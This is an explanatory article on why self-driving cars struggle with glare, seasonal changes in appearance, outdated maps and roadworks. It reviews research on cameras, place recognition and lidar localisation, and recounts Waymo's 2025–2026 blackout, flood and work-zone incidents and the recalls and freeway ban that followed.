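Traffic lights are a difficult case because the system has to recognise a small lamp and its colour. A very bright red lamp first saturates the red pixels. If the exposure is long enough, the green and blue pixels also saturate, and the lamp looks white in the image. Sunlight reflecting off the front of a traffic light makes all the lamps brighter, so the lit one stands out less. For example, a lit lamp with a brightness of 3,000 units is six times as bright as an unlit one at 500. If reflected sunlight adds 5,000 units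 to each, the lit lamp is only 1.45 times as bright.

*LightFormer* (2023), a model that decides whether a car may enter a junction, failed on some distant traffic lights when the surroundings were very bright or very dim. At night, other lamps misled it. The researchers thought this would be very hard to fix in software because the image had already lost so much detail.

One long-proposed answer to glare is a high-dynamic-range (HDR) camera. A*STAR's *Helping driverless cars see red (and green and amber)* (2019) described a system that combined an HDR camera with a neural network for recognising traffic lights. More recent work, such as *The ATLAS of Traffic Lights* (Polley, Polley and colleagues, 2025), still treats traffic-light recognition as a task for cameras, so other sensors offer little backup.

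*GLARE*, by Gray, Moraes and colleagues, is a dataset of 2,157 dashcam pictures of traffic signs taken in sun glare. Detectors trained on ordinary sign pictures performed much worse on it than those trained on pictures with glare. But *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) found that the glare is mostly in the sky rather than on the signs. Only one sign is labelled in each picture, even when there are several. The dataset is therefore better for testing whether detectors can find signs in unusual light than whether they can find signs hidden by glare.

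A more recent test at the US standards institute NIST is also hard to interpret. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 48 km/h and averaged the confidence of five object detectors. They wanted an average of at least 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of 25.55 metres. With glare from straight ahead, the average at that distance was about 0.40, and it did not stay high until about 8 metres from the sign.

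The team described this as a catastrophic failure caused by glare and an altered sign. But the same altered sign also scored about 0.40 at the stopping distance with a high sun and clear weather, so glare may have added little. The team also set the simulated sun 10 degrees below the horizon, a setting it used elsewhere for night.

### What a better camera can record

A lens hood blocks light from sources outside the picture, but not inside it. Coatings reduce reflections from the lens, though light can still bounce off plastic and paint inside the camera. Alam and colleagues note that, to limit cost and size, cameras on self-driving cars often have simpler lenses without anti-glare coatings, which produce more glare than high-end cameras do.

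An HDR camera can take a long exposure for the dark parts of a scene and a short one for the bright parts, then combine them. Exposures of 10 and 0.1 milliseconds differ by a factor of 100, which can extend the camera's dynamic range by up to 40 dB. The car moves between the two exposures, so objects may not line up in the combined image. LED lamps that flicker too fast for people to notice can also appear dark in a very short exposure.

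Another design avoids the delay by placing large and small pixels on the same sensor. In *Anti-Aliasing Snapshot HDR Imaging Using Non-Regular Sensing* (2026), the large pixels have three times the area of the small ones. They therefore collect three times as much light with only 1.7 times the random variation, so they record dark areas better. The small pixels saturate later and preserve the highlights. The difference in area adds about 10 dB of dynamic range, far less than the two exposures add in the example above.

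Researchers have also proposed a modulo sensor, whose pixels start again from zero when they fill up. An 8-bit pixel that receives 300 units of light records 44, because it resets at 256. Software estimates the number of resets from neighbouring pixels. *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that a standard detector, without retraining, worked better with such images than with ordinary ones under extreme saturation. *Autoregressive High-Order Finite Difference Modulo Imaging* (2025) tested a related method on KITTI, a collection of driving images. Both results support the idea, but a car camera would have to handle moving objects and sharp edges, where the number of resets can change abruptly.

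Some detail disappears only after the sensor has recorded it. *ILLRAW* (2026) explains that camera software traditionally converts the sensor's raw counts into an image designed for human vision. Suppose this software turns every raw value above 3,000 into pure white. A lane marking at 3,800 on asphalt at 3,200 disappears from the finished image, but a network that receives the raw counts could still detect it. If both the marking and the asphalt had reached the sensor's maximum of 4,095, the raw counts would not distinguish them either.

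Detectors that use raw counts have not yet fully realised this advantage. *ILLRAW* attributes the limited performance of many earlier methods to designs that were not made for raw data. *Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions* (2024) notes that many researchers tested their methods on artificial raw images without realistic noise or dynamic range. Tesla has announced a "direct photon count" feature. NHTSA, which is investigating nine crashes in poor visibility, has asked the company whether the feature reduces glare.

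### What software can remove afterwards

Software needs the brightness of a light source to subtract its stray light, but the source is usually saturated in the image. Alam and colleagues estimate its brightness from the darkest pixels elsewhere in the image. These would be almost black without glare, so most of the light recorded there must be stray light. The software uses the glare spread function to calculate the source's brightness from these pixels, then subtracts the source's stray light from the whole image. The method needs enough dark areas, and it cannot reveal an object hidden inside the saturated patch.

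The team tested its method on a laboratory tunnel scene and on night images from a self-driving car. The results for a few selected night images show how much the choice of method matters:

| Processing | Objects detected | Traffic light detected | Lane points detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | yes | 316 |
| Alam and colleagues | 17 | yes | 388 |
| C2PNet (haze removal) | 16 | yes | 313 |
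| PFFNet (haze removal) | 14 | no | 193 |
| Unsharp masking | 14 | no | 313 |
| Laplacian filter | 13 | no | 12 |

A gain of two detections is weak evidence with so few objects. On the full set of night images, the method beat the best alternative by about 5% in object detection, 18% in object recognition and 1% in lane detection. The detector dates from 2020, so a current one might benefit less. The lost traffic light illustrates a more general risk, because a program that removes unwanted bright spots can also remove a lamp the car needs.

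Ma and colleagues found that newer flare-removal networks also have this problem and are often too slow for driving. Their system leaves the image unchanged. A small network estimates how strongly flare has affected each object the detector proposes, and a second one adjusts the object's confidence score accordingly. In tests with simulated flare, this improved detection more than earlier methods did. It can restore the confidence score for a faint cyclist, but only if the detector has already proposed a box for the cyclist.

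## Why can a car fail to recognise a street it has driven before?

A car can fail to locate itself even when its camera takes a sharp, well-exposed picture. Suppose it first drove a street in July. By January snow covers the roofs and the road, the trees are bare and the sun is low. Most of the pixel values now differ from those in the stored pictures, although the walls, windows and street corners have not moved. (Roadworks pose a different problem, because they change the layout itself.)

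### From a picture to a position

Visual place recognition starts with a mapping drive, on which a car stores pictures with their positions. A neural network turns each picture into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers that summarises it. Training adjusts the network so that pictures of the same place get similar vectors and pictures of different places get dissimilar ones. When a car returns, the network turns the new picture, known as the query, into a vector, and the software looks for the closest stored vector.

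The closest vector is only a candidate match. To check it, the software picks out distinctive points in both pictures, such as the corners of windows, and pairs points that look alike. Some pairs will be wrong, but if both pictures show the same place, a single change of camera position accounts for most of the pairs. Pairs from two different streets rarely fit any single change of position.

The software can then compute the exact position, because the map holds three-dimensional coordinates for many of the paired points. The software looks for the camera position and direction, six numbers in all, from which those points would appear where they do in the query.

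If a street's appearance has changed, this procedure can fail during the search because the closest vector belongs to another street. It can also fail later, when the software has found the right street but has too few correct pairs of points to compute a position.

Researchers usually score the search by Recall@1, the share of queries for which the most similar stored picture is a correct match. In most street tests, a match is correct if the stored picture was taken within 25 metres of where the query was taken, according to Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *AdaptVPR*.

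### A snowy street that matches the wrong street

In a simplified example, a vector has only three numbers. The first mostly reflects how white the scene is, and the other two reflect the shapes of the buildings. The numbers in a real vector rarely have such simple meanings. The map holds a summer picture of Mill Street and a snowy one of Station Road. The car is now on Mill Street in snow.

| Picture | Vector | Distance from the query |
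|---|---|---|
| Query: Mill Street, snow | (0.7, 0.8, 0.3) | |
| Stored: Mill Street, summer | (0.2, 0.8, 0.3) | 0.50 |
| Stored: Station Road, snow | (0.7, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.36 |

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For Station Road it is √(0.3² + 0.2²), or 0.36. The buildings match Mill Street exactly, but the software picks Station Road because snow changes the vector more than a change of street does. A geometric check might reject Station Road, but it can confirm Mill Street only if the search also returned that street. Software therefore often checks the five or ten closest pictures.

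A car takes many pictures along a street, and this offers another way out. Suppose it takes three on Mill Street, and the software compares them in order with three consecutive stored pictures from each street:

| Stored pictures | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Street, summer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Station Road, snow | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.71 |
| Park Lane, snow | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.75 |
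| Church Road, snow | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 1.77 |

Every frame from a drive down Mill Street can match the wrong street when it is compared on its own. But the wrong street changes from frame to frame, and a car cannot jump from Station Road to Park Lane between frames. When the image differences are summed over the whole sequence, Mill Street has the lowest total, even though it is never the best match for a single frame.

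### SeqSLAM and the Nordland railway

Michael Milford and Gordon Wyeth introduced this approach in 2012 as SeqSLAM, where SLAM stands for simultaneous localisation and mapping. SeqSLAM also rescales each distance relative to those of neighbouring stored pictures, which helps when a whole snowy stretch resembles the query. A large body of work followed, as Talbot, Garg and Milford (2018) note in *OpenSeqSLAM2.0*, a software toolbox for the method.

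In an early experiment in the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Robotics Challenges and Vision (RCV2013)* (2014), directly matching single winter pictures with summer ones failed. SeqSLAM, which matches sequences of pictures, did well, and it did better with longer sequences. It improved further when software first predicted what each summer scene would look like in winter.

Nordland, a standard test for place-recognition methods, is a set of recordings from the front of a train on the same Norwegian line in all four seasons. *DeepSeqSLAM* (Chancán, 2020) used all 728 kilometres, matching winter pictures to a map made from summer ones. It kept one picture every ten seconds, or about every 200 metres, and allowed sequences of only two pictures. SeqSLAM's average precision was 2%, while a network trained on sequences reached 72%. SeqSLAM was designed for far longer sequences, so the result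 mainly shows how much SeqSLAM depends on them.

*Mapping, Localization and Path Planning for Image-based Navigation using Visual Features* (2018) tested SeqSLAM on Oxford RobotCar, a collection of drives along one route through Oxford over a year. The map came from a rainy drive, and the query pictures came from drives in snow, sun and cloud. SeqSLAM clearly beat picking the best match for each picture, but it still misplaced some pictures that the paper's own method located.

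A car in traffic also stops and changes speed much more than a train does. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* points out that SeqSLAM assumes the two runs are well aligned and can do poorly when their frame rates differ.

### Better vectors

Later progress came mostly from vectors that change less with the season. The 2016 network NetVLAD, long the standard method for comparison, sorts the local features of a picture into groups and records how they differ from each group's centre. *Region Matters* (2026) reports that its Recall@1 on Nordland was 6% with winter queries and a summer map. CosPlace (2022) reached 59%. Such figures depend heavily on the set-up; for example, NetVLAD scored 33% on another version of the Nordland test.

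The next big improvement came from DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained on general images. AnyLoc uses its features without any training on places, while SALAD adjusts the model for place recognition and learns how to combine its features into one vector. Berton and Masone (2025), in *MegaLoc*, compared both with NetVLAD on MSLS, a set of street pictures from 30 cities with changes of season, weather and light. NetVLAD scored 55%, AnyLoc 59% and SALAD 88%. Pretraining alone helped little on these streets, and most of the gain came from adding training on places. AnyLoc's vectors are also so long that they would have needed 560 gigabytes of memory for the 2.8 million pictures in a map of San Francisco.

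MegaLoc, the two researchers' own model, uses SALAD's design and is trained on five datasets combined. The table compares it with older and newer models by Recall@1. BoQ and EDTformer are other networks built on DINOv2, and "+ AdaptVPR" means that Chen and colleagues added artificial pictures to the training data.

| Model | Nordland, winter to summer | Tokyo 24/7, day and night | SF-XL Night, San Francisco |
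|---|---|---|---|
| NetVLAD (2016) | 6% | 70% | 7% |
| SALAD (2024) | 90% | 95% | 47% |
| MegaLoc (2025) | not tested | 97% | 53% |
| BoQ + AdaptVPR (2026) | 96% | 97% | 50% |
| EDTformer + AdaptVPR (2026) | 90% | 98% | 56% |

AdaptVPR addresses a shortage of training pictures that show the same place in several conditions. A vision-language model selects changes that suit a street picture, and an image generator then adds snow, darkness, rain or vehicles. The software keeps a result only if it looks different enough from the original and its distinctive points still line up with those in the original. Chen and colleagues made 160,000 pictures this way, at least 31,000 of them with snow.

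BoQ's score on Nordland rose by 5.3 percentage points with the artificial pictures. Part of such gains may come from retraining itself, because many of the baseline scores came from earlier papers. The largest reported gain was 9.2 points, on a set of 76 pictures with blocked views. When the team retrained BoQ on real pictures only, it scored 1.3 points lower on that set than with the artificial ones, a difference of one picture. On pictures of San Francisco at night, the difference was 2.4 points. The team did not report this comparison for Nordland.

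*QdaVPR* (2026) also uses altered pictures, but adds a second network that identifies which of six artificial conditions a picture belongs to. Training pushes the main network towards features from which the second network cannot identify the condition, so that the vector keeps less information about the weather. Altered pictures alone raised Recall@1 on Nordland from 88% to 89%, and adding the second network raised it to 93.5%. Other weightings of the second network's part in training gave between 89% and 93%, so the benefit depends on careful tuning.

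### Which tests are close to solved

Scores on the Nordland dataset are close to the maximum for the milder seasons. With summer pictures as the map, the five networks that *QdaVPR* compares scored 96% to 98% on spring pictures and over 99% on autumn ones. On SVOX, which matches Oxford RobotCar pictures with Google Street View, they scored about 99% in snow and 96% to 98% at night. Scores on Tokyo 24/7 are also close to the maximum, and because it has only 315 queries, one percentage point is about three pictures.

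Winter scores on Nordland overstate accuracy because the usual rule accepts a match up to ten frames away. The 27,592 frames cover 728 kilometres, or about 26 metres per frame on average, so a "correct" match can be more than 250 metres off. Chen and colleagues also tested with a limit of one frame, which is much closer to the 25 metres usually allowed for streets. Under that limit, SALAD scored 76% and BoQ 81%, or 90% with the artificial pictures. Nordland is also easier because its train camera keeps almost exactly the same viewpoint, whereas a car may return in another lane.

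Image retrieval still matches close to half of night pictures of San Francisco to the wrong place. The search covers 2.8 million stored pictures, and the viewpoint changes along with the light. Among the remaining errors across their tests, Berton and Masone found some pictures that better models could probably place and others that models are unlikely to place soon. Other errors came from wrong GPS labels or from matches just beyond the 25-metre limit for a correct answer. Berton and Masone concluded that image retrieval for localisation is "almost" solved.

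That judgement may be fair for a car, even though the night score is low. A car usually has a rough position from satellites or from its last few minutes of driving, so it rarely needs to search a whole city.

### Knowing the street and knowing the lane

A match within 25 metres identifies the street but is too imprecise for steering. A car 1.9 metres wide in a lane 3.3 metres wide has 70 centimetres to spare on each side, so its position has to be accurate to a few tens of centimetres.

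Toft, Sattler and colleagues (2017), in *Benchmarking 6DOF Outdoor Visual Localization in Changing Conditions*, built the first benchmark that measures how season, weather and darkness affect the accuracy of estimating a camera's position and direction. ("6DOF" refers to the six numbers that describe these.) They made a three-dimensional map with 6.8 million points from one overcast November drive in the Oxford RobotCar dataset, then used it to try to locate about 12,000 pictures from nine other drives. The table gives the share placed within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees of their true position and direction, and within 5 metres and 10 degrees.

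| Method | Snow, 25 cm | Snow, 5 m | Night, 25 cm | Night, 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetVLAD | 7% | 92% | 0.2% | 16% |
| Active Search | 37% | 94% | 0.5% | 3% |

NetVLAD returns the position of the most similar stored picture, so it finds the right part of the street but rarely the exact spot. Active Search matches individual points and computes a position from them. In snow, both found the street more than nine times out of ten but usually missed the 25-centimetre accuracy target.

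Active Search placed only 25% of pictures within 25 centimetres of where they were taken on an overcast summer day, fewer than in snow, so snow was not the main reason for the misses. The team explains that most of the pictures mainly show building façades, which change little with the seasons. In Oxford, direct sun did more harm than snow because it overexposed some pictures.

Plants change much more than building fronts. The benchmark also includes drives around Pittsburgh, with a map made in April before the leaves came out. Active Search placed 53% of pictures without foliage within 25 centimetres of their true position, but only 29% of those with foliage. It placed 13% of pictures taken in parks that accurately, compared with 55% in urban areas.

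Snow can still prevent precise positioning if it covers the points close to the car. If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the car is 10 centimetres further to the left than the software assumes, a point on a wall 50 metres ahead shifts by 1,000 × 0.1/50, or 2 pixels. Turning the camera by about a tenth of a degree also shifts the point by about 2 pixels, so the software can hardly distinguish a sideways error from a small turn using a distant wall alone. A kerb 5 metres away helps distinguish them because the same 10 centimetres shift it by 20 pixels. If snow buries the kerb, the road markings and the low walls, the skyline may still be enough to identify the street, but the car's sideways position becomes uncertain. In Oxford, façades close to the road probably supplied the nearby points, so the benchmark provides little evidence about performance in a suburb where the houses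 stand well back behind snowbanks.

At night, the software did poorly even at finding the street. The cameras used a long exposure, which blurred the pictures, and the software found few points that matched the daytime map. Using single pictures, Active Search placed 4% of all night pictures, including those in rain, within 5 metres of their true position. With a sequence from three cameras, and the car's motion estimated from the same pictures, it placed 23%. It reached 42% when it searched only the correct 100-metre section of the map, as a car with a rough estimate of its position could. Even then, only 4% were within 25 centimetres.

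These are old methods. By 2020, *Dense Semantic 3D Map Based Long-Term Visual Localization with Hybrid Features* (2020) could list two that placed 11% to 12% of the night pictures within 25 centimetres and nearly half within 5 metres. In daytime, they placed about 54% within 25 centimetres and 96% within 5 metres. Better matching has probably raised these figures since. The benchmark's reference positions can themselves be off by up to about 10 centimetres, which limits how precisely it can measure accuracy. *4Seasons* (2023), a later dataset, adds that Oxford RobotCar covers only urban streets.

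### Maps of shape instead of appearance

Lidar and radar maps record where surfaces are, so a wall appears much the same in them in summer and winter, by day and by night. To find the car's position, the software lays a new scan over the map, pairs each scanned point with the nearest point in the map, and moves the whole scan to shrink the gaps. It repeats the last two steps until the scan hardly moves.

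The University of Toronto has collected data suited to testing this. The *Boreas* dataset (2022) covers one route, driven repeatedly over a year with a camera, lidar and radar, including in falling snow. *Boreas Road Trip* (Lisus, Papais and colleagues, 2026) added eight routes. On suburban roads, lidar measured the car's sideways position to within 2 centimetres on average, and radar to within 7.

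Snow affects lidar by changing the shapes themselves. After a heavy snowstorm in the suburbs, snowbanks lined the road, and the team compared drives and maps from before and after:

| Map | Drive | Sideways error | Vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 1.4 cm | 3.0 cm |
| Clear | Snowbanks | 2.5 cm | 18.9 cm |
| Snowbanks | Clear | 2.2 cm | 17.1 cm |
| Snowbanks | Snowbanks | 2.1 cm | 5.6 cm |

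The software matched the top of the snow to the ground in the map, so its estimate of the car's vertical position was off by almost 20 centimetres. Its estimate of the sideways position, which matters for keeping to a lane, stayed accurate, presumably because houses and other upright surfaces still matched the map. A map made in snow removed most of the vertical error, but only while the snow lasted.

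Roads without distinctive shapes caused much worse failures than snow did. In a tunnel and on an elevated motorway, one stretch of wall looks like the next, so a scan fits equally well in many places along the road. Lidar failed to stay within 3 metres on all 12 of those drives. Radar failed on all four motorway drives and two of the eight tunnel drives. On the six tunnel drives where radar succeeded, its average error was 10 centimetres across the road and 89 centimetres along it. Over all routes, lidar failed on 14 of 42 drives and radar on 11. The team had tuned the software almost entirely on suburban and industrial roads, so some of these failures may be avoidable.

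Changing vegetation is also a problem for radar and lidar. On farm roads driven a month apart, where plants and parked machinery had changed, radar failed on four of nine drives and lidar on none. On a forest road, lidar failed on two of three drives and radar on none. *One year in a forest* (2026) tested localisation between summer, autumn and winter on more than 4 kilometres of subarctic forest routes. The best method across seasons, 2Fast-2Lamaa, uses lidar and motion sensors. Its error exceeded 2% in two winter cases.

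### Satellites and radar below the road

Satellite positioning does not depend on what the street looks like. Lisus and colleagues combined it with motion sensors and corrections from a fixed ground station, and their horizontal errors stayed below 2 centimetres under an open sky. In the city centre, where tall buildings block and reflect the signals, positions for the same spot differed by up to 80 centimetres between drives. A tunnel cut off reception for about 50 seconds. The team calculated these positions after each drive, using data from before and after every moment. A moving car has only the earlier data, so its positions will usually be less accurate.

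Ground-penetrating radar detects landmarks under the road. An antenna beneath the car sends radio pulses into the ground, and pipes, stones and boundaries between soil layers reflect part of them back. The pattern of reflections differs from place to place, so the software can compare it with a map from an earlier drive. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed such a system for cars. Darkness and leaves do not affect the radar, and snow on the surface affects it very little. But it needs an advance survey of every lane and a large antenna close to the road. Wet or salty soil weakens the pulses and can alter the pattern, and digging up the road can destroy it.

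Even with an exact position, the car needs its cameras, lidar or ordinary radar to detect how much of its lane is still open, because a snowbank may cover half of it.

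## What happens when the road itself has changed?

A stored map shows the road as it was when a mapping car last drove it. Since then, a road crew may have closed a lane with cones, shut a ramp or painted new lines beside half-removed old ones. A flood can make a road impassable for a few hours, and a power cut can turn off its traffic lights. A car that relies on the old map may plan a path through roadworks even if it knows its position to the centimetre.

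### A map helps until it is wrong

An HD map can limit the car to legal paths, and it covers road beyond the range of the sensors. In *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2021) warn that software that treats such a map as certain can make confident but incorrect assumptions about the road.

An outdated map can also cause errors in the car's estimated position. When a kerb is closer than the map shows, the software normally adjusts the estimate, which introduces an error if a road crew has moved the kerb. Walls and signs that still match the map usually show whether the estimate is wrong or the kerb has moved, but a long work zone can hide or replace many of them at once.

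A car without an HD map avoids this problem but depends more on the lines it detects, which may conflict. Stripping paint off asphalt often leaves a scar of a different shade. One of Lambert and Hays's recordings shows faint dark strips where the old lines had been. A lane detector is trained to detect long, narrow stripes that contrast with the road, so it may mistake the scar for a lane line. On wet asphalt or in low sun, the scar can stand out more than the new paint.

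To find out how often maps become outdated, Lambert and Hays divided the maps of six US cities into squares of 30 by 30 metres. Over five months, lane lines or pedestrian crossings changed in about seven of every 1,000 regularly visited squares in Pittsburgh, and in fewer than one of every 1,000 in Palo Alto. The chance that a square on a car's route had changed was about 1 in 18,000, which works out to roughly one change per 540 kilometres of city driving. These figures leave out temporary closures, which are far more common in cities.

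### How software checks the map against the road

One older method compares two estimates of the car's position. Both use the car's measured motion, but the first combines it with satellite positioning and the second with matching detected lanes and road edges to the map. If the two estimates diverge, the map may be wrong.

Lambert and Hays instead trained a network to compare the map with the camera image directly. The software draws the mapped lanes and crossings as they would look from the front camera, using lidar to leave out any that an object hides. It stacks this drawing with the camera image and with masks that show where a segmentation network found road and markings. If the map is correct, each mapped line lies over a painted one. The trained network classifies the stack as a match or a mismatch. A version that processed the camera image and the map separately and combined them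 only at the end did no better than guessing on real changes.

Real changes were too rare to train on, so the team made artificial ones by editing correct maps, for example by deleting a crossing or adding a cycle lane. They then tested the networks on real changes recorded by a self-driving fleet. The scores average the accuracy on changed and unchanged places, so guessing gives 50%.

| Input to the network | Artificial changes | Real changes |
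|---|---|---|
| Map only | 84% | 54% |
| Map and photograph | 86% | 68% |
| Map, photograph and segmentation masks | 84% | 72% |

The network in the top row never received a picture of the road, yet it did as well on artificial changes as the best network. It had learned to spot oddities in the edited maps, such as asymmetrical crossings. A good score on artificial changes therefore didn't show that a network was comparing the map with the road.

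Randomly leaving out the map or the masks during training raised the best score on real changes to 73%. This network recognised 72% of changed places and 74% of unchanged ones. Suppose a car passes a million squares, of which about 55 have changed. At these rates, the network would detect 40 of the changes and raise about 260,000 false alarms. Combining many frames, or reports from many cars, would remove many false alarms, but a worn line can cause the same error every time. Lambert and Hays judged the accuracy far too low for use in a car. Their network was small even for 2021, and a current one would probably do better.

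The team left cones, barriers and temporary lanes to object detectors.

### Can a detector recognise roadworks?

Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024) collected 7,416 pictures from 18 US cities for *ROADWork Dataset* and labelled 15 kinds of objects found in work zones, such as drums, barriers, arrow boards and workers. Work zones were rare in earlier driving datasets. The team searched two large ones, BDD100K and Mapillary, and found fewer than 1,000 pictures of work zones, which made up 0.4% of the first and 2.3% of the second. The search counted only pictures with at least three such objects filling a tenth of the image, so it missed smaller work zones.

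The team first tested two general-purpose detectors that search a picture for whatever objects a user names. Their average precision (AP) on work-zone objects was 2.9% and 4.2%. A standard detector trained on the new pictures reached about 30%, or 48% when a looser fit between box and object counted as correct. The objects were therefore recognisable in the images, but the general detectors had mostly not learned what they looked like. All these detectors are several years old, and newer general models may detect work-zone objects better.

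A detector trained in one city works less well in another, because barriers, panels and police cars look different there. The team trained a detector on labelled pictures from one city and adapted it with unlabelled pictures from the others. With the looser fit, its AP was still lower than that of a detector trained on labels from all the cities, by 5 points for cones and 21 points for vertical panels, the striped boards that mark the edge of a closure.

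Signs matter as much as cones because a temporary sign may override the permanent ones. A text-reading network read 56% of the words on work-zone signs correctly, but only 13% on signs smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels. Cropping and enlarging each sign raised the 13% to 35%. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a sign 1.2 metres wide appears 32 pixels wide from 37.5 metres away. A car at 105 km/h covers that distance in 1.3 seconds, so a system that can't read the sign from farther away has very little time to change lanes.

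Recognising each object perfectly is not enough. In one recording, a worker holds up a "STOP" sign, waits for a lorry to pass and then turns the sign to "SLOW". The car may now go, although the cones and barriers have not moved.

Ghosh and colleagues also trained a network to predict the path a human driver took through a work zone, using an image and the path so far. Its predictions were within half a degree of the driver's path in 75% of cases. Half a degree is about 44 centimetres at 50 metres, a large part of the spare width in an ordinary lane. A predicted path may differ from the driver's and still be safe, so not every miss is an error.

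Nearly all the pictures were taken in daylight and fair weather. Road crews often close freeway lanes at night, when there is less traffic, and the dataset provides almost no evidence about how well detectors work then.

### Traffic lights without power

A map can help at an unlit traffic light. A camera may miss the signal at night, and a car relying on the camera alone might treat the junction as one without signals. If the map records the signal, the software can still account for it. TechSpot's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* explains that Waymo's cars, which carry such maps, treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns.

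In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Many of Waymo's cars stopped in the streets and added to the traffic jams. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm a choice, and so many requests arrived at once that the responses were delayed.

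Suppose 30 people can each answer a request in 20 seconds, for a total of 90 requests a minute. If 800 cars each send one request an hour, about 13 arrive per minute. If a blackout causes each car to send one every five minutes, 160 arrive per minute, and cars begin to queue for answers.

According to Waymo, the cars mostly recognised the dark signals, and the failure was in the response. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the company then updated its fleet to cross such junctions "more decisively". The update reduces waiting but also removes some human checks.

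### Floodwater that the car detected

A shallow puddle and a deep flood can look the same from a car. Muddy water hides the road surface from a camera, and smooth water reflects most of a lidar pulse away from the car. A map that includes the height of the road could help the software estimate the depth, but the software would still have to find the water's edge. If the map shows that the lowest point of an underpass is 60 centimetres below that edge, the water there is about 60 centimetres deep.

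On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road in San Antonio. According to the company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed but drove on. It ended up in flowing water, and Waymo had not yet recovered it when KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026) was published. The car responded wrongly to a hazard it had detected, though a better estimate of the water's depth might have made it stop.

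Four days later, Waymo decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles running the affected software. As an interim remedy, it changed its maps and barred the cars from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. In its reply, NHTSA required an amended report describing the final remedy.

Despite the restrictions, another Waymo car stopped in Atlanta in May in water almost up to its headlights, and the company suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). The recall concerned only faster roads, so the restrictions may not have applied to some flooded city streets.

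On 18 November, a storm brought San Francisco 59 millimetres of rain in a day, nearly its usual total for the month. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had reduced its fleet in response to the forecast, but at least five cars stalled on flooded streets, according to the mayor. One passenger waited half an hour before remote staff moved the car to the right-hand lane. Waymo paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m.

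The reports do not establish whether the cars failed to detect the water, stopped because they detected it, or broke down in it. Each would need a different remedy. A car that stops at the edge of a flood, for example, has avoided the water but may still block a junction that ambulances need.

Waymo suspended the service again at 4 a.m. the following Monday, before the forecast storms arrived. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. Such a pause uses the weather forecast to narrow the operational design domain (ODD), so the cars do not have to assess the water themselves. It depends on the forecast being accurate, and it leaves the city without the service.

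### Cars inside closed freeway lanes

Waymo's other recall of 2026 concerned roadworks and covered 3,871 vehicles. The company's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway work zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

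The Phoenix cars misread the scene. Road crews had planned these closures in advance, so an up-to-date map could also have kept the cars out. Waymo said that in the Bay Area, the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both.

These causes are hard to separate because both can lead to the same decision. Suppose a planner gives each path a penalty and chooses the path with the lowest one. Staying in the lane behind a hazard has a penalty of 40. The penalty for driving between the cones is the penalty for entering a work zone multiplied by the estimated probability that there is one.

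| Case | Probability of a work zone | Penalty | Cost of entering | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone not recognised | 0.30 | 100 | 30 | Enter |
| Zone recognised, penalty too low | 0.95 | 35 | 33 | Enter |
| Zone recognised, penalty high enough | 0.95 | 100 | 95 | Stay |

This is a simplified illustration, not Waymo's actual method, but the company's remedy addressed both causes. The new software recognises work zones better and gives them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slows the car when the car may already be in a work zone.

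Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and cones stand out in a lidar scan, so these events are not evidence of a weakness specific to cameras. Reading a closure sign does require a camera, but the filing does not attribute the missed signs to any one sensor.

All the affected cars had the new software by 29 June. Passenger rides on freeways resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

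California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the decision on 17 November. In a statement in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active work zones. It said the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo also stopped offering freeway rides in its other markets but still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

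Neither the DMV nor Waymo has given a specific cause for the November work-zone event. It may have been the same fault as in May or a new one, but the software update did not prevent it.

### How much do these events count against Waymo's safety record?

Waymo stresses that the work-zone event on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, found Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix to be 76% lower than that of human drivers. The institute's researchers cautioned that the comparison is difficult because people and companies report crashes differently.

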